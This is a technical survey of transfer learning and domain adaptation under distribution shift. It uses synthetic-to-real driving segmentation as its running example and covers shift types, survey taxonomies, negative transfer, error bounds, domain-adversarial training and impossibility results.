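# Transfer learning and domain adaptation as sources of robustness under distribution shift

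## Distribution shift and two ways of preparing for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It usually lowers accuracy, sometimes sharply. Transfer learning and domain adaptation are two ways of preparing for it. Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one dataset or task for another, which today mostly means starting from a model already trained at very large scale on other data. Domain adaptation fits the model to the new data, which are often unlabelled. Engineers often combine the two, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from each.

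Driving is a standard test case. A car's camera system has to work out which parts of an image are road, pavement or people, so its model assigns a class to every pixel, a task known as semantic segmentation. Training such a model takes images that people have labelled pixel by pixel. For Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from 50 cities in and around Germany, this took about 90 minutes per image. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) sped up the labelling by using images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Their software sat between the game and the graphics card and recorded which shape, surface texture and shading program had produced each pixel. Once a person had labelled a patch in one image, the software could copy that label to every patch with the same combination in every other image. They labelled 25,000 images in 49 hours and estimated that doing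 so by hand would have taken at least 12 person-years.

Richter and colleagues found that training on the resulting dataset, GTA5, plus a third of CamVid, an earlier set of labelled real street images, gave better results than training on all of CamVid alone. Models trained only on the game do worse on real streets than on new game images. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Adaptation Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, show a frame of real street video in which a game-trained model fails to identify road, people and cars properly. Romijnders, Meletis and Dubbelman (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Normalization Layer for Unsupervised Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, report that a model trained with GTA5 labels only scored 62.1 on new game images and 34.8 on Cityscapes, on a scale where 100 means that predicted and true regions coincide for every class.

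The 62.1 is the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on new data like the training data, and the 34.8 is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on data from a different distribution. Researchers still use the terms this way. For example, *Better than Average* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in segmentation, uses game images as the in-distribution data and Cityscapes as the out-of-distribution test.

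The gap has since narrowed considerably. Englert and Dubbelman (2025), in *VFM-UDA++*, started from a much more heavily pretrained network and reached 71.8 on Cityscapes with GTA5 labels alone. Adding unlabelled Cityscapes photographs to the training brought a model of the same size to 79.8, and training on the real Cityscapes labels brought it to 85.0. Adaptation therefore recovered 8 of the 13.2 points between the model trained only on GTA5 and the one trained on Cityscapes labels. The rise from 34.8 to 71.8 does not measure the effect of pretraining alone, because the network and the training recipe also changed.

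### Domains, tasks and kinds of shift

The usual vocabulary comes from Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning*. A domain is a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over them, P(x). A task is a set of possible labels together with the rule that links inputs to labels, written P(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. In the driving case, the game and the street are different domains because, although both consist of colour images, an image that is common in one may be very improbable in the other. The task is to sort pixels into 19 classes such as road, car and rider. The game is the source domain, which has labels for training, and the street is the target domain, on which the model must work.

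Pan and Yang define transfer learning as using knowledge from a source to help with a target that differs from it in domain or task. Transfer can also make performance on the target worse, which they call negative transfer.

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, count the labels as part of the domain, so a new labelling rule makes a new domain rather than a new task, as it does for Pan and Yang. Pan and Yang's narrower sense of "domain" is more useful here because it separates a change in the pictures from a change in what the labels mean.

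The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), and the common kinds of shift are named after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Light and surfaces look different in the game's images than in photographs taken in Germany, but a picture of a car would be labeled "car" in either case.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Undoing the Damage of Label Shift for Cross-domain Semantic Segmentation*, found that trucks and walls are more frequent in GTA5 than in Cityscapes, while bicycles and riders are much less frequent. The assumption that P(x|y) stays the same is most natural where the label causes the input. In a medical example from *ELSA* (2023), prevention changes how many people in a region have an infection, but the infection produces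 the same symptoms in those who catch it.

*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) defines conditional shift as a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same. For example, a rendered pedestrian looks different from a photographed one, even if pedestrians are equally common in both sets of images.

These terms overlap. A clear image nearly determines its label, whichever dataset it came from, so the game's odd look is covariate shift under one factorisation and conditional shift under the other. A change in P(y|x), the labelling rule itself, also goes by similar names. Kouw and Loog call it concept shift when P(x) stays the same, while Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call it semantic shift whether or not P(x) changes. The labelling rule differs somewhat between the driving datasets. *Semantically Consistent Image-to-Image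 Translation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the "train" class in Cityscapes includes street-cars, which closely resemble what GTA5 labels "bus", and that one of the game's car models is labelled "truck" throughout.

The distinctions matter because each kind of shift calls for a different repair. Under pure label shift, Bayes' theorem gives the correction directly. Writing S for source and T for target,

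Pₜ(y|x) ∝ Pₛ(y|x) · Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y).

Suppose the game-trained classifier gives a pixel a 60% chance of being truck and a 40% chance of being bicycle, but trucks are half as common on the target streets as in the game and bicycles are twice as common. The weights become 0.3 for truck and 0.8 for bicycle, which raises the probability of bicycle to about 73%. Liu and colleagues apply this correction to the driving data, but they first train the features so that each class has a similar distribution in both domains, because the label shift assumption would otherwise be false. Since the target images have no labels, they estimate how common each class is on the target streets from the model's own predictions.

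The standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each source example by Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x), so that source images typical of the target count for more. Both distributions concern inputs only, so one can estimate the ratio without target labels. But weighting requires source and target inputs to overlap, since reweighting rendered frames cannot make up for a lack of photographs. *RLSbench* (2023) notes that the methods with strong guarantees apply when the target's inputs fall within the range of the source's. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to a changed labelling rule is impossible without labelled target data, because unlabelled images give no evidence of the change. Conditional shift also has no general solution without assumptions about how P(x|y) may change. Much of the theory of domain adaptation consists of such assumptions and the error bounds that follow from them.

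### Features, pretraining and fine-tuning

Deep networks make a different approach possible. A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the layer above, and these intermediate numbers are called features. In an image model, early layers typically respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or faces. If some features are useful for both street photographs and game frames, the network does not have to learn them from the game.

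Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, divide a network into a feature generator, which makes up most of it, and a small head that turns features into answers for one task. Pretraining is the first, usually large, round of training. Afterwards, engineers usually keep the feature generator and replace the head with a new one for the new task. In fine-tuning, they continue training on the new data and let all or most of the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, change. They can also freeze the pretrained weights, or hold them fixed. In the extreme case, called linear probing, they freeze all the features and train only a single linear layer on top of them. Linear probing takes little compute and can neither damage nor improve the pretrained features.

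Some methods fall between freezing a pretrained network and training all of it. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) describes methods such as Rein, which freezes the pretrained network and trains small modules between its layers, and VLTSeg, which trains the whole network. With GTA5 labels, Rein reaches 66.4 on Cityscapes and VLTSeg reaches 65.3. The two start from different pretrained networks, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether freezing is better.

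For a long time, pretraining in computer vision meant learning to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects and animals. Even the model that Romijnders and colleagues adapted from video-game images to real street scenes was first pretrained this way. A "source-only" baseline with this pretraining therefore already involves a good deal of transfer learning, though no domain adaptation.

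Foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks, extend the idea. Two of them, CLIP and DINOv2, appear often in work on distribution shift. OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and texts, pulling the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without labels or captions. One network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself when the two receive different views of the same image. Neither method needs anyone to assign images to classes, which is why the training datasets can grow so large.

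### Who has which data

Adaptation methods also differ in how much of the target their developers have to hand, and a score means little without this information.

In ordinary transfer learning, developers have at least some labelled target data, and they fine-tune or probe a pretrained model on them. In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), they have labelled source data and unlabelled target data. UDA suits driving well, since cars constantly collect street images but labelling them is expensive. Englert and Dubbelman's method, for instance, trains the model on its own confident predictions for the street images as if they were true labels.

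Domain generalisation is stricter because the developers have no target data and want one model that performs well on several unseen targets. Schwonberg and Gottschalk complain that the field does not always follow the rule against target data. In a test of transfer from synthetic to real images, the rule should exclude all real images, yet many methods use ImageNet photographs to vary the style of the synthetic ones. The two researchers consider this reasonable engineering but say it makes comparisons less fair. A similar objection could apply to foundation models, whose web-scale training data very likely include many images of real streets.

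In test-time adaptation, the target data arrive only when the model is already in use. They have no labels, and the model adjusts as they arrive, perhaps one batch at a time. *Semantic Bridging Domains* (2026) tests a method of this kind on the same game-to-street pair and on a shift from Cityscapes to ACDC, a set of real street images taken in difficult conditions such as night and fog.

### Two meanings of robustness

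The literature uses "robust" both for a model that does well on the known target it was adapted to, such as Cityscapes, and for one that copes with shifts nobody prepared it for. People who worry about self-driving cars often mean the second. Romijnders and colleagues complained in 2018 that evaluations covered only the source and target domains. They observed that someone who adapts a model from Germany to China would also like it to work elsewhere in Asia.

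Englert and Dubbelman measured both by scoring their models on Cityscapes and on WildDash2, a more varied set of road scenes that they kept out of training.

| Training data | Cityscapes | WildDash2 |
|---|---|---|
| GTA5 with labels | 59.2 | 53.7 |
| GTA5 with labels, Cityscapes without | 77.1 | 61.3 |
| GTA5 with labels, five real datasets without | 73.4 | 63.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets with labels, five real datasets without | 78.6 | 67.1 |

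Adapting to Cityscapes raised the score by 17.9 points on Cityscapes and 7.6 on WildDash2, so preparing for one target also helped with another, but less than half as much. Replacing the Cityscapes images with a broader mix of real images that included Cityscapes lowered the Cityscapes score by 3.7 points and raised the WildDash2 score by 1.7. Adding more labelled synthetic data then raised the Cityscapes score by 5.2 points, more than offsetting the drop, and raised the WildDash2 score further. Even WildDash2 is a fairly easy test of robustness to unforeseen conditions, because it also consists of ordinary road scenes with the same classes to find.

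Evidence that a model handles a known target is therefore weak evidence that it handles shifts it wasn't prepared for, and vice versa. The classic error bounds concern a known target, as do layer experiments, which transfer features to a new labelled dataset. So do most segmentation papers and standardised re-tests of adaptation methods, which adapt a model to a target and score it on the same target. Fine-tuning experiments provide evidence about unprepared shifts when they test the model on datasets that weren't used in its training. Comparisons across hundreds of trained models also provide such evidence, and often look for effective robustness, meaning out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy would predict. Reports from deployment cover both situations. A hospital that installs a new scanner can collect images from it before relying on the model, whereas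 a self-driving car on an unfamiliar road in bad weather has to rely on its earlier training.

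## What the surveys classify and what they leave untested

Five surveys published between 2010 and 2025 classify methods of transfer learning and domain adaptation, each by a different rule. One common approach to the driving problem shows how much the rules differ. Engineers take a network pretrained on ImageNet and train it on labelled game images. At the same time, they train it to fool a domain discriminator, a second network trained to predict from the first network's features whether an image came from the game or the street.

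### Five ways of sorting

Pan and Yang (2010) classify transfer learning by whether the source and target share a task and by which of them has labels. In inductive transfer, the tasks differ and training requires at least some labelled target data. In transductive transfer, the task stays the same but the domain changes and only the source has labels, so this setting includes unsupervised domain adaptation. In unsupervised transfer, neither the source nor the target has labels. An example is clustering a small dataset with the help of a much larger one.

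Pan and Yang also classify methods by what each one transfers, which can be reweighted source examples, features, model parameters, or relations between entities. A method that transfers relations might apply what it learned about professors and their students to managers and their workers.

The driving method combines two of these settings. The step from ImageNet to the game transfers parameters and is inductive, since the classes change and the game images have labels. The step from the game to the street transfers features and is transductive. Pan and Yang found parameter transfer only in inductive work, so their table has no place for the now routine practice of starting domain adaptation from pretrained weights.

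*A Survey on Deep Transfer Learning* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2018) defines deep transfer learning as transfer learning in which the function learned for the target is a deep neural network, and divides it by technique into four families.

Instance-based methods reweight source examples, as covariate-shift correction does, and add them to the target's training set. TrAdaBoost, which needs a few labelled target examples, trains a classifier in rounds, each time reducing the weight of source examples that seem to mislead it.

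Mapping-based methods transform both sets of examples into a new feature space where they look alike. A typical training objective is

L = L_C + λ · D²(source, target),

where L_C is the classification loss on labelled examples, D is the distance between the average source features and the average target features, and λ sets how much that distance counts.

Network-based methods reuse part of a pretrained network. For example, researchers have reused networks trained on photographs of everyday objects to classify glitches in gravitational-wave detector data. Adversarial-based methods use a discriminator to find features that are useful for the task but do not indicate which domain the data came from.

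The driving method is both network-based and adversarial-based. Pretraining sets the starting point for training and a discriminator changes the training that follows, so a method can easily use both. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that most practical applications combine several techniques.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) describes over forty approaches and divides them into those that work on the data, such as weighting source examples or transforming features, and those that work on the model, such as sharing parameters. It discusses the discriminator under the model, with other deep-learning methods, even though the discriminator's purpose is to change the features.

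Jiang and colleagues classify methods by the stage at which they are used. Pretraining comes first, followed by task adaptation if the target has labels, or domain adaptation if developers have to use labels from a source. The ImageNet weights belong to pretraining and the discriminator to domain adaptation. This scheme is the most useful for asking how much each contributes, because an experimenter can change one while keeping the other. Domain adaptation also includes methods that restyle labelled source images to look like the target before training on them. Jiang and colleagues note that restyling can correct for differences in texture or lighting but may fail when the camera angle differs, and that engineers can combine it with methods that align features.

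Wu and He (2025), in *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, ask how well knowledge will transfer and whether people can trust it. They treat the discriminator as one of many ways to measure the difference between two distributions. Other measures help a developer choose among pretrained models. Fine-tuning every candidate would show which is best but takes too much computation, so researchers have devised scores that only need to rank the candidates correctly. LEEP, for example, needs a single pass of the target data through each model. However, Jiang and colleagues point out that some pretrained models do better than others under linear probing but worse after full fine-tuning, so a score based on how easily a linear layer separates the classes may favour the wrong model.

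Wu and He explain what they mean by trust with an example of two farmers. One wants to predict the nitrogen content of sorghum from light reflected by its leaves but has few labelled samples. The other has labelled data on maize. The maize farmer may worry about privacy, and the sorghum farmer may worry that the borrowed knowledge is biased, hard to explain or deliberately corrupted.

Wu and He's scheme classifies test-time adaptation under privacy, because the source owner can share a trained model without sharing the data. A standard domain discriminator does not allow this, since it compares source and target examples during training. An attacker can also make that training align the wrong classes by changing source images in ways people do not notice. Resistance to such tampering is called adversarial robustness, which has little to do with the "adversarial" training of a network against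 its discriminator.

### When transfer does harm

Pan and Yang observed that most researchers studied what to transfer and how, and took for granted that the source was related enough to help. Few had studied how to avoid negative transfer. Jiang and colleagues define it, for pretrained models, by a "negative transfer gap":

NTG = ε_T(h(U, T)) − ε_T(h(∅, T)).

Here ε_T is the error on the target, h(U, T) is a model pretrained on data U and then adapted to the labelled target data T, and h(∅, T) is a model trained on T from scratch. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive.

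The gap can vary widely between datasets in the same survey. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs with 3,060 training images, a network trained from scratch scored 72.6. The same network pretrained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels, scored 92.1, a gap of −19.5 points. On Stanford Cars, with 8,144 training images, the scores were 91.4 from scratch and 91.3 with pretraining. That gap of +0.1 is technically negative transfer but too small to mean much.

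Jiang and colleagues say that the gap depends on how closely source and target are related, how much labelled target data there is, and the adaptation method. For example, pretraining a language model to judge whether one sentence follows another hurts it on tasks that label individual words. Methods that gain more from a related source also tend to lose more with an unrelated one. Some of their other examples do not meet their own definition. They report that pretraining on legal documents alone works better for legal classification than pretraining on more varied text, but this compares two kinds of pretraining and has no baseline without pretraining. They also cite a finding that ImageNet pretraining brings no benefit on a large object-detection dataset if training lasts long enough, so the gap there is near zero.

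Zhuang and colleagues add that similarity can be misleading. For example, people who know Spanish may use the wrong words in French because the languages are so close.

The formula does not carry over directly to unsupervised domain adaptation, where the target has no labels from which to train a model from scratch. The practical comparison there is with source-only training, and adaptation can do worse. Wu and He cite work showing that exactly matching the source and target input distributions may cause negative transfer, and Jiang and colleagues note that matching the overall distributions may align examples from different classes. Wu and He also describe a test on recordings of animal sounds in which methods that adapt without source data sometimes did worse than no adaptation.

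### Why collected scores cannot rank the methods

Surveys mostly collect results from papers in which researchers propose a new method and choose the data, preprocessing and competing methods for testing it. Pan and Yang list scores from three papers that used the same collection of newsgroup posts and the same pair of topics, recreation and talk. An ordinary support vector machine classifier scored 87.3%, 60.2% and 68.2% in the three papers. TrAdaBoost scored 92.0% in the paper that introduced it and 72.3% in a later paper that proposed a competitor. In each paper, the newly proposed method scored highest. Pan and Yang attribute the varying scores to differences in preprocessing and warn that the methods are hard to compare directly.

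Zhuang and colleagues compared twenty methods on three datasets: Amazon reviews of four types of product, Reuters news articles, and Office-31, which shows 31 kinds of object in online product pictures, webcam images and high-resolution photographs. They ran the methods with default or recommended settings and averaged three runs, but copied some scores from earlier papers. Only TrAdaBoost used labels from the target domain. The scores below are average accuracies in percent.

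| Dataset | Methods tested | Baseline | Lowest method | Highest method | Methods below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Reviews | 10 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 83.4 | 5 |
| Reuters-21578 | 13 | 61.9 | 56.7 | 76.7 | 4 |
| Office-31 | 7 | 70.1 | 81.6 | 90.6 | 0 |

On the Amazon reviews, half the methods did worse than a simple classifier trained only on the source domain, and a method designed for images scored lowest. The ranking also changed between datasets. Structural correspondence learning (SCL), which uses words that behave alike in both domains to connect the other words, came second of ten on the Amazon reviews and tenth of thirteen on Reuters. Zhuang and colleagues describe the results as "just for reference".

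The copied baselines are a bigger problem. The twelve baseline scores for the Amazon reviews are the same ones that Pan and Yang printed, from a paper by SCL's inventors. In that paper, SCL averaged 76.7, about 2 points above the baseline. When Zhuang and colleagues ran SCL, it averaged 82.1, almost 8 points above the same baseline. For the kitchen-to-books pair, its score rose from 66.1 to 86.3. A likely cause is that the two teams prepared the reviews differently, in which case rerunning the baseline would have changed its scores too.

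The baseline on Office-31 is AlexNet, a network from 2012, while at least three of the adapted models use the much deeper ResNet-50. The gap between them therefore reflects both adaptation and a better pretrained network.

Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this by building a shared software library and running many methods with the same training length and image processing. Their results suggest that authors' choice of datasets makes new methods look better than they are. They note that earlier papers on fine-tuning usually reported results on individual datasets, such as aircraft or cars, where methods that hold the model close to its pretrained state do well. In their tests, one such method, DELTA, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.2 points on aircraft but scored 7.1 points lower on a dataset of scenes and half a point lower on average over ten datasets. Jiang and colleagues also found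 that many domain adaptation methods that lead on small datasets do poorly on large ones.

The surveys are a good guide to which methods exist and what data each requires. A developer who wants to know which method will work best should look for tests that keep the network, data preparation and tuning the same across methods.

### Shifts nobody prepared for

Most of this literature assumes a known target domain. Pan and Yang include this assumption in their definition of transfer learning, as do Tan and colleagues. Zhuang and colleagues scored every adapted model on the domain it had adapted to. Wu and He mention methods for unseen domains, including training a model across several organisations and then using it at a new one. But their treatment of adversarial robustness concerns deliberate tampering, and a model that resists tampering may still fail in fog or with a new camera.

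Jiang and colleagues treat generalisation to unseen domains as a related but separate field, yet they report the most relevant results. They list how accurately models trained on photographs classify ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 sketches of the same classes, without any adaptation. The ResNeXt-101 network scored 29.4% after standard ImageNet pretraining and 54.9% after pretraining on a much larger set of loosely labelled Instagram images.

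Adapting the stronger model on unlabelled sketches with a domain discriminator raised its score from 54.9% to 56.5%, and the best of the six methods tested raised it to 62.4%. Broader pretraining had added 25.5 points and the best adaptation method added another 7.5, even though only the adaptation method was aimed at sketches.

This comparison favours pretraining in two ways. The Instagram images may well have included drawings, in which case sketches were not entirely new to the model. Adaptation was also applied after pretraining, which may already have removed the easier errors. The same kind of discriminator raised the accuracy of a weaker network, a ResNet-50, from 35.6% to 52.7% on a different target set of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

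## Theory: when source labels can guarantee accuracy on a target

A developer with labelled game images and unlabelled street images cannot measure a model's error on the street images, but learning theorists have worked out what the developer could still infer about it. The best-known result is a bound on this error for problems with two labels, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Most later work on alignment either builds on this bound or criticizes it.

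### The bound, term by term

Choose a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones. For every classifier h in that class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the shares of target and source examples that h gets wrong. The divergence d(S, T) measures the difference between the two domains that classifiers in this class can detect. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class can achieve.

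Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source examples and some fraction of target examples. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target example, then either h* is wrong too or h disagrees with h*. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, this rate is at most ½ d(S, T) above their rate of disagreement on the source. That source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ, since λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

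Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If this domain classifier is wrong on a share e of the examples, with equal numbers from each domain, the estimate is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2e).

The divergence is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier makes no errors (e = 0).

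Suppose a model has a source error of 0.05 and the domain classifier is wrong 10% of the time. The divergence is then 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and adding half of it to the source error gives a bound of 0.85 + λ. Even if λ is 0, this bound is almost useless, because it allows the model to get 85% of target examples wrong, while tossing a coin would get 50% wrong. A good domain classifier would probably make almost no mistakes in telling game frames from street photographs, and the bound would then exceed 1.

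Even 0.85 is too optimistic. A valid bound needs a divergence at least as large as the true one, but training a domain classifier tends to underestimate it. Another classifier in the class might separate the domains better, and finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. The divergence in the bound also involves disagreements between pairs of classifiers, which can reveal differences between the domains that no single classifier can.

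Finite samples add another term to the bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers of complexity 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews from each domain, the sampling term in their theorem is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao (2026) notes that such bounds can also be valid but numerically loose for models large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

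Estimating λ requires target labels, and a developer with enough of them would have little need to adapt a source model. For the reviews, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues argued that λ is negligible because a single classifier could give positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight for every product. This judgement about language is plausible, but the unlabelled reviews cannot confirm it.

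The bound was more useful for comparisons. With clothing reviews as the target, source products whose reviews were easier to tell apart from clothing reviews gave higher target error. The theory also covers combining many source labels with a few target labels by minimizing a weighted average of the two errors. For a divergence typical of the reviews, the best weight on the source falls to zero once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, even unlimited source data would not help, because more source examples reduce random error but cannot remove the difference between the domains.

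### Domain-adversarial training

The bound also holds when a classifier works on features instead of raw inputs, and a network can change its features during training. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) used this to turn the bound into DANN, a training method meant to reduce both the source error and the divergence. A small divergence means that even a good domain classifier makes many mistakes, so DANN trains the network to produce features that make the domains hard to tell apart.

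The network has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain discriminator. The discriminator does the job of the domain classifier above, but on features that keep changing. The training objective is

L_label − w · L_domain,

where L_label is the label predictor's loss on source examples, L_domain is the discriminator's loss on examples from both domains, and w sets the balance between them. The feature extractor and label predictor try to make this quantity small, while the discriminator tries to make it large by reducing its own loss.

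One training step runs as follows:

1. The feature extractor turns source and target images into features.
2. The label predictor classifies the source features, and the discriminator guesses the domain of every image.
3. The label predictor and the discriminator each adjust their weights to reduce their own losses.
4. The feature extractor adjusts its weights to reduce the label loss and increase the discriminator's loss.

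Ordinary training software would move the feature extractor in the direction that reduces both losses, and so make the domains easier to distinguish. Ganin and colleagues prevent this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. In the forward pass, the layer leaves the features unchanged. In the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, it flips the sign of the signal coming from the discriminator. The update for the feature extractor's weights θ, with step size μ, becomes

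θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − w · ∂L_domain/∂θ).

The layer has no weights of its own, so engineers can add it to almost any network. After training they discard the discriminator.

In a small demonstration, the source was two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, and the target was the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network learned the source but made errors on the target, while DANN classified both perfectly.

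The label loss discourages the feature extractor from giving every image the same features. No discriminator could then distinguish the domains, but the label predictor could not classify the source images either. However, nothing in the objective controls λ. With fixed features, λ depends only on the data and the class of classifiers. When training changes the features, it can also change λ, and neither the label loss nor the discriminator's loss would reveal the change.

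### A perfect alignment with every label wrong

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example of this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier that calls everything between −½ and 1½ positive makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ = 0.

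Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can do better than guess. But the source positives now lie above ½ and the target positives below it. The source input −0.25, which is positive, and the target input 1.75, which is negative, both end up at 0.75. Whatever label a classifier gives to 0.75, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. This holds at every point between 0 and 1, so

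ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

for every classifier h. A classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong. λ has risen from 0 to 1, while the source error and the divergence that the developer can measure are both zero. The 2010 bound still holds, but it now says only that the target error is at most 1.

A feature extractor that still added 1 to source inputs but replaced each target input x with 2 − x would have worked. It would have matched the domains just as well and mapped the positives in both domains to the same place. The source labels and unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases, so the training data gives no reason to prefer the good alignment over the bad one. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives another small example in which the training objective reaches its minimum while the target error is arbitrarily bad.

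These examples do not show how often real networks find bad alignments. A network's architecture, pretrained weights and training procedure all favour some feature maps over others, and a map that swaps cars with road may be hard to learn. But neither the bound nor Ganin and colleagues' argument for DANN includes these preferences.

### When the classes differ in frequency

In Zhao and colleagues' example, half the inputs in each domain are positive, so a perfect alignment could still allow accurate predictions in both domains. If the domains differ in how common the classes are, every perfect alignment causes errors.

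Suppose that 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier on those features must call the same share of examples positive in both. A classifier with no source errors therefore calls 50% of target examples positive. Since 90% of them are positive, it gets at least 40% of the target wrong. Allowing some source errors can reduce the target error, but the two error rates still add up to at least 40%. For example, a classifier that calls 70% of examples positive is wrong on at least 20% of each domain.

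Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, proved the general form of the case with no source errors: the target error is at least the difference between the two shares of positives. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

The formula applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. The Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example above, the label distance is about 0.38, so with perfect alignment the formula gives a total error of at least 0.07. The true minimum is 0.40, so the formula is much less precise here, but it also covers partial alignment. Zhao and colleagues note that it is not always tight.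 In their example with the shifted intervals, it gives 0 although the errors add up to 1.

They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images: MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Target accuracy could have fallen because the discriminator forced together datasets with different proportions of each digit, or because training gradually matched the wrong digits to each other, but the curves do not show which.

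The same difficulty arises with the driving data, because the two datasets have different shares of trucks and bicycles. If training with a discriminator made their features match exactly, some pixels of one class would have to match pixels of another.

### Why no algorithm can do without these assumptions

These failures concern feature alignment, and a cleverer algorithm might avoid them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined what any algorithm could guarantee with labelled source examples, unlabelled target examples and no target labels. They considered three assumptions:

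- the divergence between the domains is small;
- λ is small;
- covariate shift holds, so the same input has the same label probabilities in both domains.

A small divergence and a small λ are enough for ordinary training on the source to work on the target. Many adaptation methods assume covariate shift instead. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of these conditions. If one is missing, then even under covariate shift, for any algorithm and any amount of data there are cases where the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the target wrong.

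A simple example shows why λ matters. Many evenly spaced points lie on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target. The available classifiers can only cut the line in two at some threshold. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of source and target points, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so their labels can't conflict. But the training data would be the same whether the target points all had label 0 or all had label 1. Whatever classifier the algorithm produces, its error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so it must get at least half the target wrong in one of them. The theorem extends this to any class of classifiers that is much simpler than the set of possible inputs.

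To see why the divergence matters, suppose the source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1. Each available classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold on the source is 0.7, which is wrong only between 0.9 and 1. If a developer reweights the source to resemble the target, only source points between 0.9 and 1 count. They all have label 1, so the best threshold moves to 1.

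If every target label is 1, reweighting gets the whole target right and ordinary source training gets it all wrong. If every target label is 0, the results are reversed. λ is small in both cases (0.2 and 0.1). The developer sees the same data in both, so cannot tell whether reweighting will help or hurt. As described, the case with label 0 violates the covariate shift assumption. For the theorem, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues restore the assumption by alternating source and target points between 0.9 and 1, as on the line of odd and even points. The theorem covers threshold classifiers and many broader classes, including linear classifiers.

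Reweighting is only supposed to work when the source covers the target. The researchers point out that giving every target point a tiny probability in the source would meet this requirement without changing the outcome, because a realistic sample would almost never include those points.

The theorems describe worst cases, and their examples depend on labels that may change completely from one point to its neighbour. Image labels are usually more stable, since a slight change in a picture of a car rarely turns it into a picture of a road. An algorithm can exploit this stability, but doing so adds an assumption about how labels vary. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of these data can be unlabelled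 target examples, which proves that such examples can help.

### Weaker alignment and better estimates

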